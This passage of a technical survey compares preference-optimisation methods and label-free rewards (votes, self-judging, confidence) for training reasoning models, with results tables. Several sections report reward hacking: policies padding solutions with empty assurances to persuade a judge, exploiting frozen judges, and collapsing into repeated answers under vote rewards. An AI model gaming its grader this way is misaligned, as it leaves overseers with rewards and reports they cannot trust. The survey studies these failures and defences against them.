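Halving the highest learning rate preserved nearly all of the mathematical ability and about two-thirds of the chat gain. The SimPO run with Llama 3 Instruct that scored 50.7% also used the highest rate. The learning rate hardly affected Google's Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy was 87.4% before training, 88.5% after DPO and between 87.4% and 88.3% after SimPO.

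Results from other groups also vary widely. Starting from Llama 3 Instruct, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, measured a fall from 74.8% to 73.5% with DPO and to 71.3% with SimPO. Jang and colleagues measured a fall from 78.1% to 51.2% with DPO and to 56.6% with SimPO. The two groups disagree on the size of the damage and on which method does more, so the training settings probably matter at least as much as whether there is a reference model. On logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, Jang and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 10.9% to 7.2% with DPO and to 3.3% with SimPO.

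All these runs used chat preferences, so they measure how much mathematical ability a model loses as it learns to chat, not how well each loss function teaches mathematics from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

### Stability without an anchor

Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in properly tuned SimPO runs. The policy also stayed fairly close to its starting point, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of pretrained models. But they measured this closeness by KL divergence on chosen answers from a held-out set, which could miss probability moving to answers unlike any in the data. They warn that, without explicit regularisation, the model could reach a low loss and still degenerate, a form of reward hacking.

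Their experiments with γ, the target margin, show a mild version of this. As they raised γ, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. The chosen answers also became less likely on average. As with DPO, both answers in a pair can become less likely without raising the loss.

SimPO is less stable in that its results depend heavily on its settings. Jang and colleagues found that its win rate varied widely with γ, and the GSM8K results above depended heavily on the learning rate. DPO has a similar weakness. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied β for two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models and measured AlpacaEval 2 win rates. They also recorded how often the policy gave the chosen answer in a held-out pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

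| β | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: pairs ranked correctly | Tülu 2: win rate | Tülu 2: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Loosening the constraint helped at first but then did damage. The best β for one model was already too small for the other. Ranking accuracy kept rising even when the Tülu 2 model had degenerated. This weakens one argument for SimPO, that it ranks pairs by likelihood more accurately than DPO.

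Liu and colleagues also removed the reference model from DPO without adding SimPO's other changes. The resulting loss did not beat DPO with a well-chosen β. Tuning β also put DPO ahead of ORPO, whereas earlier results had put ORPO ahead.

### When the reference model holds the policy back

A reference model can do harm because it is usually the model that training is meant to improve. If it is weak, the KL constraint penalises useful changes along with harmful ones. The reference model also becomes outdated as the policy improves, because its targets still reflect the old model's mistakes. One remedy is to update the reference model during training, as iterative GRPO does. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 Base, a version of DPO that does this had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 31.8%, compared with 24.3% for ordinary DPO and 30.7% for SimPO.

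A stronger model can also serve as the reference. Liu and colleagues found that this helped only when the stronger model was similar to the policy, for example in architecture or pretraining data.

Adding a constant margin does not always correct the reference model's mistakes. Under IPO, the optimal policy's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers equals the reference model's gap plus a constant. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 10 and the constant is 5, the optimal policy still favours it by 5. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) therefore suggests either a constant large enough for every pair or a separate margin for each.

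Yuan and colleagues' method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces Δ_ref in the DPO loss with max(0, Δ_ref). This changes the loss only when the reference model wrongly favours the rejected answer. In the earlier example, the reference model favoured the rejected answer by 10 and training narrowed this to 4. With β = 0.1, DPO's margin is 0.6 and its gradient weight is 0.35. HyPO treats the reference model as neutral, so its margin is −0.4 and its weight is 0.60. HyPO therefore keeps pushing the policy strongly towards the chosen answer while the policy still ranks the rejected one higher.

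Reference models often assign a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the preferred one. Even a reference model already trained with SimPO did so in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. That figure is based on total log-probabilities, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in answer length.

In the most controlled test, Yuan and colleagues changed only the clipping and kept the same starting model, data and settings. HyPO's answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, clipping raised DPO's win rate from 24.3% to 28.8%, still below SimPO's 30.7%. The full method reached 34.7%, but it also used a SimPO-trained model as its reference and added a constant margin. Its lead over SimPO therefore depends partly on SimPO training, and doesn't show that clipping with an ordinary reference model is better than using no reference model.

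HyPO did not preserve accuracy in mathematics either. With Llama 3 Instruct, it scored 70.3% on GSM8K, below both DPO and SimPO. With Llama 3 Base, accuracy was 50.3% before training, 49.7% after HyPO and 54.7% after DPO. Yuan and colleagues warn that HyPO may amplify label errors, since it trains strongly on pairs that the reference model ranks in the opposite order to the label, and the reference model's ranking is sometimes correct. Using an answer key to label reasoning pairs reduces this risk.

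### Learning the margin, or doing without one

Jang and colleagues replace SimPO's constant margin with one learned from the data. Their method, implicit policy regularised preference optimisation (IRPO), is unrelated to Pang and colleagues' iterative reasoning preference optimisation, which has the same initials. They treat the chosen answers as samples from an unseen "winning" policy and the rejected ones as samples from a "losing" policy, then repeat the DPO derivation with the winning policy as the reference and a reward that discourages answers typical of the losing policy.

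The loss depends only on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, not on the probabilities themselves, which nobody can compute. Jang and colleagues estimate this ratio with a discriminator, a network trained to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. If d is the discriminator's probability that an answer is a chosen one, then d/(1 − d) estimates how many times likelier the winning policy is than the other policy to write it. Suppose d is 0.8 for the chosen answer and 0.3 for the rejected one. The logarithms of the two ratios are 1.39 and −0.85, so with β = 0.1 the target margin is about 0.22. The target is smaller for pairs that the discriminator separates less clearly.

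IRPO drops the frozen reference model but needs an extra trained network. Each run took 3.7 hours, compared with 2.0 for DPO. Tuning took 11 hours in total, much less than for SimPO but more than for DPO. With Llama 3 Instruct and the better-labelled pairs, the length-normalised version had a win rate of 52.3% on AlpacaEval 2, against 50.7% for SimPO and 46.6% for DPO. With Mistral Base, its win rate was 17.8%, against 21.8% for SimPO. Accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, still fell from 78.1% to 56.4% despite the learned margin.

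In *SimPER*, Xiao and colleagues remove both the reference model and the settings that need tuning. They report gains of up to 5.7 points over leading methods on AlpacaEval 2. But in Jang and colleagues' comparison, SimPER trailed SimPO by 6.3 to 8.9 points in all four model settings.

### Preference pairs made from units of reasoning

A more direct test for reasoning comes from Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, who trained models on pairs built from mathematics solutions. They wanted to correct a habit of reasoning models, which often find a promising approach and then abandon it for another. Their method builds each pair in four steps:

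1. The model solves a problem, and a program divides the solution into "thoughts". A new thought begins at a phrase such as "alternatively", or where the model's uncertainty spikes on both sides of a step boundary.
2. The model receives the question and one of these thoughts, and continues from there. The program suppresses words such as "wait" and "however" so that the model stays with the same approach.
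3. If the continuation reaches the known correct answer, it becomes the chosen answer. Otherwise the program discards the thought.
4. The rest of the original solution, with its changes of direction, becomes the rejected answer.

Training then applies SimPO's loss, which needs no reference model, to the two continuations. It still requires reference answers. The rejected continuation may also be correct, so the model learns to persist with a good approach more than to tell right answers from wrong ones.

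Across four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method shortened solutions by 19% to 35% on average and raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points. Although all the training problems were mathematical, it also raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a set of programming problems from 71.8% to 83.2%. Preference training may not be necessary for that gain, because a method that only adjusts the model's internal vectors while it answers reached 83.4%.

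Training a model to persist could make it continue with bad approaches. To check this, Peng and colleagues had models continue from first thoughts that another model had judged wrong. Qwen3-8B reached the correct answer 26.6% of the time after training, up from 23.5% before.

They also compared DPO and SimPO on the same material, both with full solutions and with continuations from a switching point. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

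| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 4,724 | 62.1% | 10,895 |
| DPO, full solutions | 91.8% | 4,495 | 60.8% | 10,812 |
| SimPO, full solutions | 93.6% | 2,908 | 60.8% | 9,151 |
| DPO, continuations | 92.8% | 4,594 | 60.0% | 10,628 |
| SimPO loss, continuations | 93.4% | 2,139 | 64.6% | 7,640 |

The accuracy differences are small for tests of 500 and 30 problems, but the difference in length is clear. DPO barely shortened the solutions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SimPO on full solutions also barely shortened them, and only the SimPO loss on continuations shortened them a lot. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers also shortened that model's solutions, but its AIME accuracy fell from 27.5% to between 20.8% and 22.9%.

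Peng and colleagues attribute DPO's weak effect to the difference in length between the two answers, and a calculation shows how this could happen. If the rejected continuation has 6,000 tokens, making each of them 0.5% less likely lowers its total log-probability by about 30. With β = 0.1, that raises DPO's margin by 3, enough to make the gradient small although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. The same change moves SimPO's margin by only 0.01. Length normalisation alone could therefore explain SimPO's advantage on these pairs. The comparison does not include a length-normalised DPO, which would show whether dropping the reference model contributed anything.

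## Grading reasoning without a reference answer

Other researchers keep the frozen reference model but don't use an answer key. They want to train models on problems that nobody has solved, or whose answers take a lot of work to check, so they need another way to score solutions.

### Four substitutes for an answer key

| Grader | What it uses | Score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | final answers of several solutions | 1 for the commonest answer, 0 for the rest | rewards a popular mistake |
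| Judge model | the problem and one solution | a rating, or the probability of "yes" | accepts persuasive but wrong solutions |
| Policy as its own judge | the problem and one solution | the same, from the network in training | overlooks the policy's own mistakes, and changes as it trains |
| Confidence | the policy's token probabilities | higher when the policy is more certain | rewards confident mistakes |

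Voting relies on the tendency of errors to produce many different wrong answers, which makes an answer that several solutions share more likely to be right. It also needs short answers that a program can compare, so it suits numerical problems better than proofs.

A judge model can grade work with no short final answer, but it has to understand the problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models which solve mathematics and coding problems well also tend to judge solutions well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes two biases in judges: self-preference, where a judge favours its own writing, and position bias, where the order of the answers affects the verdict.

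A common confidence score is self-certainty, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) defines as

(1/|y|) · Σ KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y_<t))

Here U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and the sum runs over the positions t in the answer. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a position with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.43, and one with 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 2.08. The formula does not measure whether the answer is right.

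Any of these scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. For DPO, a program samples several solutions and uses the highest-scoring one as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes a DPO-style loss whose score is the answer's log-probability under the current policy, which also serves as the reference model. If the policy fits this target exactly, each round squares every answer's probability and rescales the results. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after one round, and 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001 after two. The policy now gives its most likely answer far more often, without having learned anything new about the problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that rewards derived from the model itself all work by making its already likely answers more likely.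 They help as long as the answers the model is more confident in tend to be correct.

### One vote over eight solutions

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem. Five end in answer A, two in B and one in C.

| Answer | Votes | Role in the DPO pair | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | chosen | +0.77 |
| B | 2 | unused | −1.29 |
| C | 1 | rejected | −1.29 |

For DPO, the program pairs a solution ending in A with the one ending in C. It can also weight the pair by the difference in vote share, (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5, so that a narrow vote has less effect on training. For GRPO, the five majority solutions get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, which gives the advantages in the table.

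If A is correct, both kinds of training push the policy in the right direction. If B is correct, the scores stay the same, but the DPO pair contains two wrong solutions and trains the policy to prefer one mistake to another, while GRPO lowers the probability of the two correct solutions. If C is correct, DPO also trains the policy to prefer a wrong solution to a correct one.

Each further round of training entrenches the mistake. The next vote might be seven to one and the one after that unanimous, at which point there is no losing solution to pair with a winning one and every GRPO advantage is zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a vote reward, the probability of the policy's most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer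 is correct.

Taking more samples does not always make a majority vote more reliable. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors. A small sample can miss the policy's most likely answer, or that answer can be wrong. Only the first error becomes rarer with more samples. If a question has two possible answers and the policy is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time with 9 samples and 98% with 101. If the policy is right 40% of the time, the figures are 27% and 2%, so adding samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The votes alone don't show which case applies.

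### Preference pairs from votes

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested vote-based preference pairs on the base version of Llama 3 8B. In each of two rounds, the current model generated eight solutions per problem. A companion chat model generated extra problems, which needed no reference answers. The researchers kept a problem only if at least half the solutions reached the same answer, and they raised this threshold to 60–70% in the second round. Their loss combined DPO with the likelihood term from Pang and colleagues and weighted both by the vote margin. The frozen reference model was the model from the start of each round.

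These are accuracies for single answers after two rounds:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| SFT on majority solutions | 56.7% | 17.0% |
| Pairs ranked by a reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Pairs ranked by vote | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Pairs sorted with the answer key | 64.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer key, plus votes on invented problems | 66.6% | 20.5% |

Grading by vote came within a point of grading with the answer key on both tests. It also beat the reward model, even though that model was trained on data from GSM8K and MATH. The comparison with the key slightly favours voting, because the vote-based runs also used invented problems. The researchers still needed some known answers, since they chose the threshold and the best checkpoint by accuracy on labelled validation problems.

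The threshold trades the quality of the pairs against their number. Prasad and colleagues varied it for the first round on MATH and used the answer key to check the resulting pairs:

| Minimum vote share | Pairs | Chosen minus rejected accuracy | MATH accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
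| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

Filtering preference pairs with the strictest vote left the fewest labelling errors but produced the worst model, probably because too few pairs remained. Weighting pairs by the vote margin added 2.5 points on GSM8K in the first round.

On ZebraLogic, the same method raised the accuracy of the chat version of Llama 3 8B from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter model's 17.2%. The puzzles have no public training set, so the researchers trained on the test puzzles without their solutions. Most of the improvement came on easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%, compared with a rise from 0.4% to 2.5% on hard ones.

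The gains slowed quickly. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a vote over eight answers rose from 51.8% to 71.5% in the first round and fell to 71.1% in the second, although single answers kept improving. A third round added little. As the model's answers became more alike, voting helped less and it became harder to find a solution to reject.

### A policy that judges its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B as both policy and judge. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and graded them, and the grades were used to choose the preference pairs for the next round of DPO. After three rounds, it outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. It also became a better judge, so a grader does not necessarily get worse when it changes with the policy.

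Those results are for following instructions. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematics, and its remedy is to have the model judge individual steps. The likely reason, according to Prasad and colleagues, is that language models struggle to tell whether their own solutions to hard problems are correct. The model in the Hamiltonian cycle experiment learned to recognise solutions it couldn't write, but it learned from correctly labelled pairs.

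### Votes and confidence as rewards

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses the majority vote as a reward and trains on the unlabelled test questions. The trained model can beat the starting model's majority vote, and it comes close to a model trained on the same questions with their answers. Wang and colleagues also saw models solve a few problems on which the first vote had been wrong, and they suggest that reasoning learned on one problem carried over to related ones.

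In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed vote-based training for longer and tested it on separate problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a relative of GRPO, using 32 solutions per problem and 16 problems per step. The three training sets were MATH, past problems from the AIME competition, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems. At its peak, training with the vote reward roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on three held-out competition sets. That peak matched training with an answer key when the model was trained on MATH or AIME, but on DAPO it reached about 75% of the final accuracy achieved with the key.

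The DAPO run peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed. At 16 problems a step, that is about half of one pass through the data, so repeated exposure to the same problems can't explain the collapse. Training on MATH also collapsed, but only after more than two passes. In both cases, the model ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Because its answers agreed with each other, the training reward jumped even as held-out accuracy fell.

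The runs included a KL penalty against a frozen reference model, but it did not prevent the fall in accuracy. Its coefficient was 0.001, so even at a divergence of 100 the penalty would be only 0.1, compared with a maximum reward of 1. The divergence rose sharply just as accuracy fell.

Studies conflict on whether a model's confidence works as a reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the only reward. Intuitor matched GRPO with an answer key on mathematics and did about as well or better on code and other tasks outside its training. According to the paper, continuously updating the score helps prevent the model from exploiting it. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested more models with longer training, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

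### Which models benefit, and for how long

Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems, using 1,024 training problems. Voting gave lasting gains only with Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra pretraining on mathematical text. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

Wang and colleagues adapted five models to the test questions of six benchmarks and reported the final checkpoint instead of the best one. They compared TTRL with RENT, which rewards low entropy, and with their own method, an online form of DPO that learns less from narrow votes. The results on MATH-500 were:

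| Model | Before | RENT (confidence) | TTRL (vote) | Online DPO (vote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 56.5% | 70.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% | collapsed | 79.5% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2% | 64.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3% | collapsed | 57.4% | 58.4% |

Across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, the confidence reward collapsed 11 times, TTRL three times and online DPO twice. None of these collapses involved the mathematics-specialised model. Some runs that did not count as collapses still greatly reduced accuracy. For example, TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro mathematics questions from 39.5% to 10.9%.

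TTRL raised Llama's score on MATH-500 by 17 points, but Rahman and colleagues found no lasting gain for the same model. This is most likely because they tested on separate problems, while the 17-point gain was measured on questions the model had trained on. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that with so few problems, the model soon settles on one answer to each, after which the vote provides no further signal.

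The difference between model families appears to come from earlier training. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 solutions with their full reasoning. After that, voting improved its accuracy on held-out problems. When they fine-tuned on the same problems without the reasoning, voting did not improve accuracy, even with the extra pretraining.

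*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* is the most pessimistic about how long the gains last. In its experiments, every reward derived from the model itself eventually led to collapse, whatever the settings. It recommends such rewards for short adaptation to a test set and treats the number of steps before collapse as a measure of a model's prior knowledge.

### A judge that the policy learns to persuade

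Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, replaced the vote with a judge's evaluation. The judge read each solution that the policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote to a GSM8K problem and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability the judge gave to "Yes", and a variant of GRPO compared six solutions to each problem. In the main experiment, the judge was the policy itself, with its current weights.

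Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with an answer key. When the researchers kept training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy fell sharply. The policy had begun to pad its solutions with empty assurances that no other answer was logically possible, or to repeat the final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever they are asked.

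As a judge, a frozen copy of the policy's starting model worked about as well as the version that kept learning. Frozen judges from other model families were also usable, but accuracy peaked and then declined with two of them, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3.

Unlike an answer key, a judge can assess whether a solution's reasoning leads to its answer. In another test, the researchers gave policies the correct answer with each training problem, and later gave them random answers instead. Policies trained with the answer key, or with a judge asked whether the solution was correct, tended to justify whatever answer they were given. A third policy, trained with a judge asked whether the solution logically led to its answer, still solved over 80% of the problems when given random answers.

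### Small judges and simple questions

In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a judge to check the reasoning and an answer key to check the result. They trained Qwen2.5 models on multiple-choice questions from law and medical exams. In a pilot run with only the key, accuracy on the law questions rose, but the share of solutions whose reasoning contradicted the selected option also rose, from 7% to 31%.

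Their judge lists the options that the reasoning endorses, and the program lowers the reward if they don't match the final answer. Listing the options requires no legal or medical knowledge, but very small models still can't do it reliably. Of the contradictions that the much larger DeepSeek-V3 identified, a judge with 0.5 billion parameters caught 21%, one with 1.5 billion caught 40% and one with 7 billion caught 94%.

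Training against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge led to simpler, more superficial reasoning, which is easier for a weak judge to follow. The 7-billion-parameter judge had the same effect when the researchers skipped a short first stage that rewarded solutions for discussing each option separately.

Asking the 7-billion-parameter judge to find any error in the reasoning did not help either. The policy's answers were both correct and consistent 51.1% of the time, compared with 51.4% when only the answer key was used. With the simple consistency check and two-stage training, this rose to 56.0%. Final-answer accuracy was slightly lower, at 59.3% against 61.1%, so the gain came from more consistent reasoning. The key was still needed, because a consistency check alone would pass a solution that argued for the wrong option and then selected it.

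### How the answer key limits over-optimisation

With an answer key, the policy can raise its reward on mathematics problems only by giving more right answers, though it may memorise them or reach them by bad reasoning. If the reward instead comes from a majority vote among the policy's own answers, a policy that answers "7" to every problem gets full marks. A judge's score can also rise when a solution becomes more persuasive without becoming more correct.

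A grader that learns along with the policy can also drift, because the same updates change both. Under voting, a shift in the policy's answers immediately changes which answer earns the reward. Over-optimisation can also happen without drift, as the policy appears to have learned to exploit weaknesses in the SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 judges even though both were frozen.

How often the grader scores new answers also matters. With a fixed set of DPO pairs, all grading ends before training starts. Some labels may be wrong, and DPO can over-optimise for the reasons described earlier, but training cannot reinforce new answers that the grader scores wrongly. Pan and colleagues note the drawback that fixed pairs do not adapt as the policy changes.

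Each additional round of grading gives the policy another opportunity to exploit the grader. Prasad and colleagues graded new answers twice and Yuan and colleagues did so over three rounds, whereas Shafayat and colleagues did so at each of several hundred steps. The apparent stability of vote-based DPO may therefore come from having so few rounds. Wang and colleagues graded new solutions at every step of their online DPO runs, and two of the runs collapsed, which supports this explanation. They reset the reference model to the current policy at each step, so it limited each update but not the total drift. No experiment has yet compared fixed and repeated grading with everything else held constant.

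### Defences against collapse

The simplest defence is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, as a labelled validation set. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on this set as on the other test sets, so a small labelled sample was enough to find a good stopping point. Without labels, a sudden jump in reward and KL divergence is a useful warning, but in their runs it appeared only when accuracy was already falling.

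They also tried voting only once, with the original model, and keeping those answers as fixed labels. Training was much more stable than when the vote was updated at every step, and accuracy was about the same. Some of the fixed labels are wrong, but a policy can't gain reward through persuasive reasoning, as it can with a frozen judge, because the program compares only the final answer with the label.

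The harm from wrong labels depends on the model. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is the label that voting produces when it fails. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama got worse once half were wrong.

Choosing easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of the DAPO problems where the original model's votes agreed most, which can be selected without labels. Accuracy kept improving over three passes and reached about the level of training on the full set with an answer key. Other proposals make the vote stricter. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong and also learns from answers it marks as wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses outside tools to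 check solutions before counting their votes.

A panel of judges was less effective. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores given by the policy and three frozen models from other families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found phrasing that most of the judges accepted. The results for small judges suggest that a stronger judge might delay the collapse, but the experiment did not test this separately.

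Rentschler and Roberts got better results by including the correct answer in the judge's prompt, but not in the policy's, for a fraction of the training problems. When they did this for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training. With 1%, or about 75 of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, accuracy declined only slightly.

The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few answers are enough. Suppose that empty persuasion raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.95 on ordinary problems, which adds 0.054 to the reward. On a problem where the judge can detect that the answer is wrong, the probability might fall to 0.001, which lowers the reward by 6.8. If that happens on 1% of problems, the average loss is 0.068, which is larger than the gain. If the reward were the plain probability, the gain on ordinary problems would be about five times the average loss,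 so persuasion would still increase the average reward.

The result comes from one small model that had already learned to solve school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time. On harder problems, honest attempts fail more often, so a model has more to gain by persuading the grader, and 1% might not be enough.

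## DPO and PPO compared on mathematics and code

To compare DPO and PPO fairly, researchers must start both from the same model and train them on the same judgements of which answers are good. Two studies from 2024 come close to this on reasoning tasks. Xu and colleagues graded programs by running tests, and Ivison and colleagues gave both methods the same preference pairs. PPO did better in both, by a wide margin on hard programming problems but by one to three points on general tests of reasoning and code.

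### Programs graded by tests

Xu and colleagues trained three sizes of Code Llama, Meta's family of programming models. Their main benchmark was APPS, a set of problems at introductory, interview and competition level. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same tests, so neither needed a learned reward model. In PPO, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

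APPS has no preference pairs, so the researchers used an iterative form of DPO that makes its own. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and the tests sorted them into right and wrong. If all five failed, a correct program from the dataset served as the chosen answer. These are the percentages of problems solved by at least one of five programs:

| Model | Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
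|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Fine-tuning only | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 7B | Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 13B | Fine-tuning only | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| 13B | Iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 34B | Fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| 34B | Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| 34B | PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Iterative DPO lowered every score. PPO did not help the 7B model, but it more than doubled the 34B model's score on competition problems. One possible reason is that a larger model writes more programs that pass, which gives PPO more successes to learn from.

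The gap was wider on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. The researchers drew 1,000 programs per problem from each 34B model, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten to the hidden tests. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO 22.4% and iterative DPO 3.2%. Ordinary DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none. After one epoch it produced many meaningless fragments of code.

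That collapse resembles the squeezing effect described earlier. A further test on APPS points to a mismatch between the model and the data. DPO solved 12.8% of problems on average with the fine-tuned 13B model as the reference, but only 0.24% with the pretrained model, which is less familiar with such solutions. PPO fell only from 15.1% to 13.8% with the same change.

A score of zero is better evidence about this run than about DPO in general, since DPO raised the 32B model's programming score by 14 points in the OLMo 3 results described earlier.

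### Three repairs that PPO needed

PPO could also ruin a model. In Xu and colleagues' first version, with batches of 64 programs, it cut the 34B model's introductory score by more than half, well below the score for iterative DPO. Three changes, added one after another, turned this into the winning result:

| Training of the 34B model | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
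| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + large batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + slowly moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

*Advantage normalisation* subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 5 of 100 programs pass, and the value model wrongly predicts a reward of 3 for all of them. Each success has an advantage of +7 and each failure −3, so the downward pushes total 285 and the upward ones only 35. After normalisation, the advantages are about +4.36 and −0.23, so the upward and downward pushes balance despite the value model's error.

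*Large batches* make each update more likely to include a successful program. If each program has a 1% chance of solving its problem, a batch of 64 contains no success about 53% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for a batch of 512, the default in the study. Averaging over eight times as many programs also cuts the random noise in the update by a factor of nearly three.

With *a slowly moving reference model*, the program mixes a small share of the policy's weights into the reference model's after each update. If the share is 1%, the original weights still make up about 37% of the mix after 100 updates. A fixed reference model penalises the policy more and more as the policy improves, whereas a moving one allows gradual change but still resists sudden jumps. The moving model limits total drift less, which is less dangerous when tests supply the reward than when a reward model does. Some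 restraint still helped, because removing the KL penalty from PPO lowered the 13B model's average on APPS from 15.1% to 13.0%.

The table adds the changes cumulatively, so it does not show what each would achieve alone. The same changes hardly mattered for dialogue, where the average score given by a separate reward model rose from 0.532 to 0.706 with basic PPO and to only 0.718 with all three changes. Someone who tuned PPO on dialogue could therefore miss the settings that determine its results on code.

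### The same preference pairs for both methods

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. They limited each of five preference datasets to 60,908 pairs. With DPO, they trained the model directly on the pairs. For PPO, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs and then had the policy write new answers to the same prompts.

Averaged over the five datasets, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on reasoning, 2.9 higher on coding and 0.7 higher across all the tests. The overall difference was statistically significant, but PPO scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The reasoning score combines GSM8K with Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models, and the coding score covers two sets of short programming problems. Before preference training, the model scored 47.8 on reasoning and 45.1 on coding.

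| Preference data | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
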